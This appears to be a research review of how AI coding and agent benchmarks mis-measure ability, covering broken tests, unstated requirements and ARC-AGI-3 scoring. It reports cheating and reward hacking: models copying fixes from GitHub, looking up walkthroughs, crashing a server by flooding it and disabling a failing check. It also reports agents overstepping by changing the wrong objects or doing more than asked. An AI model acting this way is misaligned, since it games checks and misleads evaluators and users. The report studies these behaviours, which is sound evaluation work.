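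OpenAI's count of broken tasks includes some whose tests check so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passes. The agents classed 4.1% of the benchmark this way, and the engineers classed 9.4%. An agent that passed all of these and all the sound tasks, but never met a hidden requirement by guessing, remembering or copying, would score about 77% on the agents' count and 75% on the engineers', so lax tests alone can't explain a higher score.

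Copying is the best documented case. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model passed 351 tasks by copying the original solution word for word from GitHub. Without access to GitHub, the model still passed 237 of them, or about two thirds. The other 114 passes are more than enough to account for the gap in the table, but the paper doesn't name the model, so it may not be the one that scored 80.3%. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark in June 2026 because some models were copying fixes from the projects' histories.

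Memorisation probably contributed too. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both added footnotes to SWE-Bench Pro scores acknowledging signs of it. OpenAI had earlier found contamination to be much rarer in SWE-Bench Pro than in its predecessor, and no model could recite a complete fix.

Models can also guess an unstated requirement correctly. Dan and colleagues, of Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 tasks and identified 141, or 19%, whose main defect was a requirement missing from the instructions. In a task from the security scanner Vuls, the instructions said to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". Most of the missing requirements were similarly small, such as an exact string or the order of a list. The reviewers added most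 of them in a final pass through the benchmark, without a confirmed complaint about the task. Agents may already have been meeting many of them by following the conventions of the surrounding code.

The auditors may also have called too many tasks broken. An instruction that looks vague by itself can be clear to someone who reads the nearby code, which is partly why OpenAI gave its agents access to the code. The agents called fewer tasks broken than the engineers did. In the later review, engineers rejected the complaints about 45 of the 200 tasks that had been audited more closely, although most of the rejected complaints were that a task revealed too much.

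These explanations are compatible, and nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much each contributed, because OpenAI published its findings without identifying the tasks it had judged broken. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with a record of such problems, including the hidden requirements in its tests.

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. To check a rewritten instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and kept it only if that person's code passed the hidden tests. With GitHub blocked, Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. This figure somewhat overstates the model's ability, since the researchers had used its failures to help find faulty tasks. Even so, it leaves little doubt that a ceiling near 80% would have reflected flaws in the benchmark more than limits in the best models' ability.

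### Rules nobody wrote down

An evaluator who gives an agent internet access usually assumes it won't look up the answer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, searched records of its past evaluations for agents that had broken such assumptions. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. A model can cheat by this definition without disobeying any instruction. NIST's *Background* says that the evaluator's intent is what matters for the measurement, and that CAISI did not try to judge whether the model had understood it.

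In these cases, the evaluator has a requirement, such as "solve this yourself", that appears in neither the instructions nor the grader. An agent that violates this requirement therefore scores higher, whereas it would lose points for violating one that the grader checks but the instructions omit.

NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes several cases. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles in which the agent must break into a system or examine files to find a secret string. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 sometimes found the string in walkthroughs posted online. In a task from CVE-Bench, GPT-4o had to take down a server by exploiting a particular known weakness. It instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and it passed because the grader checked only whether the server was down. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had to fix a bug that was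 triggering an internal check, but it disabled the check instead.

Successful cheating was rare. CAISI found it in 0.3% of the Cybench records, about 0.3% of those for SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% of those for CVE-Bench. These rates are lower bounds because people confirmed every case but relied on a language model to find candidates, and it may have missed some. Attempts were much more common. Every model CAISI examined tried at least once to guess a Cybench string from the wording of the puzzle, though none succeeded. Those models date from 2025 or earlier. The rate can be much higher when a newer model has an easy source to copy from, as with the 351 copied solutions on SWE-Bench Pro.

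These cases show different things about the model. Disabling a check defeats the purpose of the request, as any programmer would know. But looking up how someone else fixed a bug is normal at work, and a model that does it may have no way of knowing that the evaluator disapproves. NIST notes that loopholes effectively penalise models that keep to the intent of their instructions, as happened in METR's threshold tasks.

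CAISI recommends closing loopholes and putting clear rules in the instructions. Stating a rule makes a violation easier to interpret, but doesn't always prevent one. In a 2025 study, METR told its agent not to look at any code newer than the version it had received. In several runs the agent found the human developer's solution on GitHub anyway, and METR excluded those runs.

### Audits beyond bug fixing

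In CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce the results of published research by running the original code. Claude Opus 4.5's score on it rose from 42% to 95%, probably the largest correction reported for a leading model, but several changes contributed. According to Anthropic, the grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible, and some instructions were ambiguous. The harness was also replaced with a less restrictive one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a 17% underestimate from overly strict numerical ranges alone. If that means 17 percentage points, it accounts for about a third of the rise.

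Kirgis and colleagues also examined the airline version of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes bookings, and must follow the airline's written policy. The researchers read records from 13 models, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed and that stronger agents failed relatively more often. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy. In eight, the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions and could misdirect the conversation. The other eight had errors in the database or the grading. Only in the nine policy conflicts did the grading clearly contradict the agent's instructions.

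The researchers scored agents by how often they would pass a task five times out of five. Removing the 25 tasks they judged faulty, half the total, raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the removed tasks must have been only 1.6%. Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost never pass would have nearly doubled the score, even if those tasks were hard but fair. How to interpret the increase therefore depends entirely on whether the tasks were faulty. The researchers checked each one by hand and later discovered that another team had reported many of the same problems, which makes the diagnosis fairly credible.

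Dong and colleagues found 23 wrong verdicts among 150 recorded failures on benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software. The errors were unevenly spread across the benchmarks. WebArena, which compares an agent's answer with a stored one, rejected acceptable work in 5 of 23 sampled failures. OSWorld, which inspects the state of the machine at the end of a task, did so in 8 of 57. In effect, these graders had a hidden criterion, because they accepted only some of the valid ways to do the task. WorkArena checks specific database records, and none of its 24 sampled failure verdicts was clearly wrong. AssistantBench relies on the live web, and 5 of its 23 sampled failures came from tasks that no longer worked, for example because a search engine was down.

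The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks reliably, but 122 of the 150 failures were genuine. The audit covered only failures, so it does not measure how often an agent passed without doing the task.

### Requirements missing from the grader

A grader can also check fewer requirements than people expect the work to meet. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the human developers' tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions in 2025 and found that none was fit to merge into the project it was written for.

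The contrast between 38% and zero overstates the study's evidence, because only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one did not work correctly. Even if half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. The study is good evidence that work can pass the tests and still not be good enough to merge, but weak evidence of how often this happens. It also used a model that is now old, with a basic harness, and both projects have unusually high standards.

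The agent's instructions left out some of the reviewers' criteria. They did not mention documentation, although they told the agent to search the project for context. They also told it to run any formatting checks, so an unstated requirement does not explain most of the formatting problems. METR's verdict that a submission could not be merged therefore covered both work the agent had not been asked to do and work it had been asked to do but did badly or skipped.

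For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 submissions from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which came from people and which from AI. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written fixes, so even experts evidently disagree about what a project requires, or change their minds.

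METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average, and roughly half of the submissions that had passed the tests would not have been merged. When METR converted the results into time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed tasks of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, but it is confident that the tests overstate time horizons by a large amount.

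The maintainers rejected some submissions for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made their reviews more lenient. The agents had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the code quality problems. The gap measures what agents deliver when nobody has told them those standards.

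METR's study also provides a check on OpenAI's audit. The maintainers looked at 31 AI submissions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of often-failed problems were flawed, but METR's sample was small and not random, and it left out the projects behind OpenAI's examples. OpenAI also counted problems whose tests could reject a good solution, while METR counted good solutions that the tests had rejected. These counts can differ because an agent may fail a faulty test and also make a real mistake. In the Pylint task, for example, a weak agent may give its function the wrong name and also draw the diagrams wrongly, so it would deserve to fail anyway. As agents improve, fewer of their failures involve real mistakes, and faulty tasks account for a growing share of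 the failures that remain.

Tests can even miss requirements that the instructions state. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 4,487 passing runs by recent models on five coding benchmarks. For each run, an AI agent compared the submission with the instructions and wrote new tests for anything it seemed to have missed. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second AI agent agreed that the instructions required the behaviour. In one task, the original tests checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. The submission passed by cutting off the end of the first file, which left it unreadable.

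By this standard, 34.4% of the passing runs violated a requirement of their task. Counting those runs as failures lowers the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%, whereas the corrections to CORE-Bench and τ-bench raised scores. Fixing only the tests that reject good work would leave these undeserved passes in the score.

The estimate relies on language models to determine what the instructions require, and it includes requirements that the instructions only imply. Yao and colleagues excluded cases where they considered the instructions too vague to blame the agent. If they excluded too few, some of the runs they counted as failures missed a requirement that the agent had no fair chance of knowing.

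## How much do scores change when the same task is fully specified?

Researchers can audit a task to find requirements missing from its instructions, but to measure how much an omission changes the agent's score, they need a paired design, which varies only what they tell the agent. Several teams used this design in 2026, mostly by removing information from fully specified tasks. Scores usually fell by tens of points, but the size of the drop depended heavily on what the teams removed and whether the agent could have recovered it.

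### Stated, inferred and true requirements

Liu and colleagues explain their benchmark, TiGanEval, with the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again", which is the stated requirement. But the shop must also charge each order exactly once. The request logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. An agent that reads the logs can add the need to charge only once to its inferred requirements, which are its working estimate of what the job needs. The grader checks the true requirements, which are those the project imposes whether or not the owner knows about them.

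In most of the earlier cases, somebody knew the criterion and left it out. Here the owner doesn't know it either, so the agent will learn little by asking and has to investigate the project.

The researchers ran each of the 64 tasks in three conditions:

- Full: the instruction states all five requirements.
- Partial: the instruction gives the owner's incomplete and sometimes mistaken account. A general prompt tells the agent to treat the owner's messages as evidence and to inspect the project's records.
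- Literal: the agent gets the same partial instruction, but the general prompt tells it to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification and forbids it to infer more from the records.

The full and partial conditions share the same general prompt, project, tools and grader. These are the results at the first submission for the eight models that Liu and colleagues class as frontier models, in percent:

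| Model | Tasks passed, full | Tasks passed, partial | Requirements met, full | Requirements met, partial | Requirements met, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 94.4 | 55.3 | 30.6 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 94.1 | 69.4 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 94.4 | 66.3 | 50.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 93.1 | 58.4 | 41.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 92.2 | 68.8 | 34.7 |
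| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 91.9 | 50.6 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 88.8 | 48.8 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 84.1 | 41.6 | 25.9 |

With partial instructions, the models' pass rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with full instructions. The share of individual requirements they met fell less, by 23 to 43 points, because an agent passes a task only if it meets all five.

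In the partial condition, the agent is told to look beyond the instruction, so if it works out a requirement, it has little reason to ignore it. In the earlier formula, w should therefore be high, and most of the gap should come from q. Some of the gap may also come from c, because the full instructions supply some of the reasoning the agent would otherwise have to do. In a task about streaming data, for example, they list each situation in which the program must close its connection, including when the caller stops reading halfway.

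The team also designed the tasks to produce a gap, so the loss of 53 to 67 points is not an estimate of what agents lose on typical vague requests. An AI agent checked that each pair of instructions gave different results, and a reference program that followed the partial instruction exactly had to fail each task. Some owners propose a wrong solution, such as splitting database text at every comma when some quoted values contain commas.

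The models met 16 to 34 points more of the requirements in the partial condition than in the literal one. The partial prompt tells the agent to treat its instructions as evidence, while the literal prompt forbids inference. No condition used an ordinary prompt that did neither, so the gap doesn't measure how much the partial prompt would help a normal agent, which could score anywhere between the two. The results do show that the models can infer a good deal when told to. Kimi-K3 met twice as many requirements in the partial condition as in the literal one, given the same message from the owner.

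### What the agents missed

When a submission fails in the partial condition, a simulated owner describes a problem they have noticed, such as a customer charged twice, and the agent can try again, up to four submissions in all. These reports helped MiMo-v2.6-Pro go from passing 28.1% of the tasks at its first submission to 62.5% by its fourth, still below the 81.3% it passed in one submission with full instructions.

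The eight models fixed 45% of the reported problems at the next submission and another 15% at the one after that. They did not fix the remaining 40% at either submission. The same models met 84% of the requirements behind those unfixed problems when the full instructions stated them. In most of these cases, the model could do the work but did not infer the requirement from the reported problem. For example, a model told only that one connection stayed open had to infer that the program must also close connections after errors and interrupted reads.

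Liu and colleagues' audit of 100 failed runs shows that agents can fail even when evidence of the criterion is available to them. In 25 runs, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and defended it through several submissions. In another 21, as described earlier, a test printed the violation and the agent never fixed it. Agents also repaired only the reported instance of a problem (11 runs), followed the owner's mistaken theory despite contrary records (10), or never ran the experiment that would have settled the question (5). Most of the other failures were breakdowns such as repeating the same call or running out of budget.

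One task shows how much the models differ. An owner called Marek wants a nightly check that compares a company's services with their declared settings. His message covers only one of the five requirements, that reordering the settings should not count as a difference. Recordings of earlier runs show another requirement that Marek never states. A fault that clears and later returns should get a new log entry, while a continuing fault should keep its old one.

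With full instructions, GPT-5.6-Luna immediately met all five requirements. With Marek's message, it met one at first and all five after three reports, including one that no report had mentioned. GPT-5.6-Sol met two at first and never improved, twice resubmitting its work unchanged. When GPT-5.6-Luna had to take the message literally, it failed even the stated requirement, because the exact rule for comparing settings was in the project's code.

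Partial instructions lowered agents' scores more on research tasks than on software tasks. The eight models kept 56% to 81% of the score they got with full requirements on the software tasks, but only 30% to 66% on the research tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that a program that violates an unstated requirement usually fails visibly when someone runs it. An experiment with the wrong control group still runs, so the agent has to learn from the records what was needed.

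None of the three models tested passed more tasks when made to plan first. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

### Missing goals, context and constraints

TiGanEval mixes many kinds of missing information, which *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates. It adapts 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks and includes seven versions of each. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do) are ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran each of five models in each of four harnesses three times on every version of every task, for a total of 20,160 runs.

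The grader measures completion, which means producing the required output through the required steps, and compliance, which means breaking none of the restrictions. A run succeeds only if it does both. The restrictions in the complete version apply to all seven, even when the agent has not seen them. These are the average results in percent:

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
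| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

When the constraints are missing, agents complete as many tasks as they do with full instructions, but none of the 2,880 runs succeeds. An evaluator would see no effect from the missing information by looking only at completion, and might conclude from success alone that the agents can't do the tasks at all.

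The zero is weak evidence about the agents' judgement, because the researchers changed more than the list of prohibitions. In one task, the agent has to find meeting times for a customer. The complete version forbids opening protected profiles or validation packets, and its description of the packet tool includes a warning that the tool exposes credentials and is not needed. The version without constraints omits the prohibition and the warning, and includes an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction fails, so, as with METR's thresholds, the instructions lead the agent away from the behaviour the grader rewards. Because the tool descriptions changed too, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the written request.

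Some of the versions without a goal are unfair in a different way. In one task, the complete version asks the agent to count the lines in a file, while the version without a goal names the file and lists some restrictions but requests nothing. The sensible response is to ask what the user wants, and agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of the runs with missing goals. Nobody answered, so an agent that asked and waited failed to complete the task.

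Huang and colleagues estimated how much answering agents' questions might have helped. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they substituted the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents had asked questions in just 4.9% of those runs. An agent can easily notice that a request has no goal, but it may have no sign that a prohibition exists. The estimates are generous, since they assume that each question received a complete answer and ignore anything the agent did wrong before asking.

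The 300-second time limit cut off 3.9% of runs with complete instructions and up to 9.5% in the other versions, but this explains little of the fall in scores. Among runs that finished in time, success was 79.2% with complete instructions and no higher than 35.1% in any other version. The limit matters more for comparing models. With incomplete instructions, it stopped 17.5% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's runs before the model had completed the task, but only 0.1% of GPT-5.6-Luna's.

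Whether a run counts as complete can also depend on the procedure the model follows. In one run, GPT-5.6-Sol submitted a report that passed the output checks, but the run counted as incomplete because the model had skipped a call to list its tools and had opened a preview dashboard. Some of the runs recorded as incomplete may therefore have produced acceptable work.

### Changes in the ranking

The models' ranking changes in both benchmarks, as in the invented example of models A and B. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna have the highest success rates with complete instructions, about 84% and 82%, but rank fourth and fifth out of five on average across the six incomplete versions. Losing first place means little by itself, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly level with them with complete instructions. More strikingly, GPT-5.6-Sol leads GLM-5.3 by about 15 points with complete instructions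 but trails it by about 7 without them. The unanswered questions do not explain this reversal, since Huang and colleagues' estimate of how much answers would help leaves the models in the same order.

The harness also affects the comparison. With incomplete instructions, switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's by 8.1.

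In TiGanEval, MiMo-v2.6-Flash ranks first with full instructions and fourth with partial ones, but its lead with full instructions is only one task out of 64. GLM-5.3-Flash shows a clearer change. With full instructions, it passes nine more tasks than GPT-5.6-Sol and two more than Kimi-K3. With partial instructions, it ties with GPT-5.6-Sol and passes seven fewer than Kimi-K3.

The rank correlation between models' scores with complete and incomplete instructions is about 0.75 for the eight models in TiGanEval and −0.5 for the five in AM-Bench. A correlation of 1 would mean the models kept the same order, and −1 that the order reversed completely. Five models are too few to establish that the relationship is negative, but a leaderboard based on complete instructions is evidently an unreliable guide to which model will cope best with incomplete ones.

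### Asking instead of guessing

An agent that notices a gap in a task can sometimes ask about it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents do this by withholding facts that they could get only by asking. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without being given a definition of "quick". Each of the 300 tasks has three to five such gaps, and another language model, playing a colleague, answers a question only if it targets one of these gaps.

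Four models passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. On software tasks, they passed 67% to 85% with all the information and 1% to 9% when they had to ask. The models were GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which now have successors.

The scores are low partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, and because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. But the models also differed greatly in how much they found out. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing facts and GPT-5.3-Codex only 14%, although their scores with complete information were less than five points apart.

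Asking questions recovered more of the lost score in *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks and gave the agent a simulated user to question. On 100 tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed all the original versions, 47 of the versions with missing information, and 78 when it could ask questions. It passed all the originals because the researchers had kept only tasks it could pass. On tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% by asking questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and stayed at 79%.

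An agent that doesn't know what an instruction refers to, and doesn't ask, can still refrain from acting. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether agents do this on 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a code project. For each job, they kept the environment and the correct action fixed and wrote 32 versions of the instruction. Some named the exact object to change, while others used phrases like "the old one" that could refer to several objects.

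The agents acted in 70.9% of runs when the instruction named the object exactly, and still acted in 59.5% when it was vaguest. Among the runs in which they acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. Results were almost the same whether the instruction placed the job on a contained system or on a shared one, where a mistake would affect other people.

Depending on the agent, agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs. Most of the models were small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may be more careful.

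The agent built on DeepSeek-V4 asked a question in only 1.7% of runs. It had both the highest rate of fully correct results (36.8%) and the highest rate of overstepping (46.3%). A benchmark that counted only correct results would have ranked it first. Such a benchmark rewards guessing because it doesn't penalize wrong guesses, which in these tasks could include deleting someone else's files.

### Is inferring the requirement part of the job?

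Liu and colleagues argue that users need agents that can work out what they have not been told. They had people read 100 sessions from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. In 56% of the sampled sessions, the opening instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The readers judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent, or reported a failure, in about half of all turns, while agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. If this is how people work, a benchmark with complete instructions overstates how well an agent will serve them.

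With 100 sessions, the 56% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the developers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs. The 52% includes any requirement for which evidence had appeared by the time the user stated it, including errors and results from earlier in the session. The sessions had 17 user turns on average, so an agent could not have had all of this evidence at the start. By the same count, nearly half of the added requirements were not inferable even by the time the user stated them.

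Others in the dispute consider a task broken if its grader checks for requirements that its text doesn't state. Anthropic's rule about task descriptions and the repair of SWE-Bench Pro both reflect this view. Trinh and colleagues reject guessing for a different reason, arguing that ordinary benchmarks give the same score to an agent that guesses a missing requirement and one that would have asked about it.

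Asking whether the agent could have discovered the requirement resolves much of this disagreement. The payment logs show whether the shop has already charged a customer whose payment timed out, and a careful engineer who read them would add the safeguard, so failing to add it is evidence of weak inference. The database doesn't define what its user means by a quick pit stop, so an agent that invents a threshold should have asked, if someone was there to answer. In the Pylint task, careful reading or a sensible question would not have led most programmers to the function name that the tests required, so a failure there is not evidence of weak inference or of a failure to ask.

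It is harder to establish that a particular requirement is discoverable. TiGanEval's human reviewers checked that the evidence for each requirement was available and allowed only one correct behaviour, but Liu and colleagues do not report having people attempt the tasks from the partial instructions. The models' results give some evidence that the requirements are discoverable, since the best model met 69% of them at its first attempt, although the instructions covered at most two of the five requirements in each task.

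Pu and colleagues tested discoverability by running agents on tasks with information deleted. They made 233 such versions from one of their source benchmarks. Agents failed every attempt at 146, had mixed results on 54 and reliably succeeded on 15. The other 18 had become different tasks. For example, if a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses the age range, an agent that lists every user has done exactly what the new request says. Repeated failure does not prove that a requirement is undiscoverable, because agents may miss evidence. A good engineer might have inferred the missing requirements in some of the 146.

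Even when a requirement is discoverable, the two sides can still disagree about what the score means. GPT-5.6-Luna passed 3.1% of the tasks when the requirements were unstated and 60.9% of the same tasks when the instructions stated them. The lower score is a fair estimate of how often the model would satisfy an owner like Marek at the first attempt, but a poor estimate of whether it can do the work. Psychologists draw the same distinction when they separately measure job candidates' ability to identify the criteria they are judged on.

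The potential harm from a wrong inference also matters. An agent that wrongly decides a shop needs an extra safeguard wastes some effort, but the owner can remove the safeguard. An agent that wrongly infers which database to delete may do permanent damage, even if a careful engineer would usually have inferred the right one from the same clues. For actions like that, a benchmark that rewards correct inferences but not stopping to ask may encourage the wrong behaviour.

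## When should an evaluation leave its goal unstated?

Some evaluations have to leave a goal or criterion unstated, as with the manager's sales figures. It is hard to leave out only that, and anything else the agent has to guess will also affect the score. Evaluators have had this problem with puzzle games that come without rules, knowledge questions where a model may admit ignorance, and safety tests that look for behaviour nobody requested.

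### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and chooses from at most seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. In one game, LS20, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target, and must discover by moving around that certain spots on the board rotate the symbol.

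*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists four abilities the benchmark should measure: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting goals, and planning. If the agent were told the goal, the benchmark would no longer test goal-setting and would test much less exploration.

The foundation checked that players could discover the goals by having about ten members of the public try each game. It kept only the games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. The first level of each game is deliberately easy, to teach the player what to do. The designers rejected later levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries, so luck is little help on those levels and b in the earlier formula is close to zero.

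The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least one person solved each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried R11L completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried BP35 did. People finished the game in 145 of all 342 attempts (42%). The goals are therefore discoverable, but an ordinary person who tries a game once is more likely to fail than to finish it.

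*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played, and analysed 144 successful attempts. One player in the maze game TU93 took a green square for the exit and headed there before anything had confirmed it. Another, in BP35, thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games and dropped the idea when it didn't work. Players compared the game with something familiar in about a quarter of the attempts. AI agents did so in 22% of the successful runs in the study, for example by likening one game to peg solitaire. The foundation tried to keep the games unlike existing ones, but some guesses evidently still come from experience with other puzzles.

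### How the scoring works

An agent earns nothing for a level it doesn't complete. For a completed level, the score is the square of a ratio:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median number among people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent scores 100% for taking 10, 25% for taking 20, and 1% for taking 100. An agent that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, but no more than 100% on a whole game. The game score is an average of the level scores, with later levels weighted more heavily. In the foundation's five-level illustration, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last.

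Suppose one agent wins all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people do on each. It scores 25%. A second agent matches people on the first three levels but never completes the fourth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The second agent has the higher score even though only the first discovered how to win every level.

To limit the cost of testing, the foundation also stopped an agent at launch once it had used five times as many actions as a person on a level. An agent that won every level just within this limit would score 4%, less than the 6.7% for winning only the first level as efficiently as a person. An agent can therefore score near zero even if it discovered the goals. To support a claim about goal discovery, an evaluator would also have to report how many levels the agent completed.

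### What the players knew about efficiency

The official prompt at launch began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Its other three sentences covered the reply format and explained that the whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The prompt did not mention the number of actions, the scoring or the cut-off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) confirms that nobody tells the models how ARC Prize will score them and they can't see their score as they play.

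The human testers may not have known that actions counted either. ARC Prize reports that people and models received identical information, including the same "system prompt" and a list of the available actions, which suggests that nobody told the people, although ARC Prize does not say this outright. The testers received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, which rewarded finishing quickly but gave them no reason to save actions. Some still reset a level after solving it to do it again more efficiently. Others rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones, apparently because they had misunderstood the bonus, and ARC Prize excluded their sessions.

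Efficiency is therefore a second hidden criterion, in addition to each game's goal. If people and AI agents have different habits, the comparison partly measures those habits, even though neither group knew that actions counted. Someone who has only been asked to win has good reason to press keys and see what happens. Liu, Warrier and colleagues found that people explored without a definite hypothesis more often than the AI agents did. Every such experiment uses an action, and squaring the ratio increases the penalty. If an agent spends 20 actions on a level where people need 10, and would have spent 12 had it known that actions counted, the omission lowers its score from 69% to 25%.

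The foundation defines intelligence as efficiency and wants to penalise agents that try everything until something works. That is a reason to score efficiency, but not to hide the fact that it is scored. The foundation could tell players to win in as few actions as possible without revealing the rules or goal of any game. It would then have to test people again with the same instruction, because the current baseline comes from people who apparently weren't given it.

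Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the omission does little to lower the best models' scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one configuration the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and took about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected an efficiency gap to remain even after models learned to win. Such models therefore fail mostly because they don't understand the game, which is what the benchmark should detect. The evidence is less reassuring about the models that scored below 1% at launch, since some of them may have understood a level but wasted actions on it.

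### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores rose extremely fast. These are results on the semi-private set, 55 games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished but sends to the companies' servers for testing:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
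| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the autumn scores but does not name the harness behind each one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with its developer's memory features switched on. Many smaller models are still near the bottom, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.8% in October.

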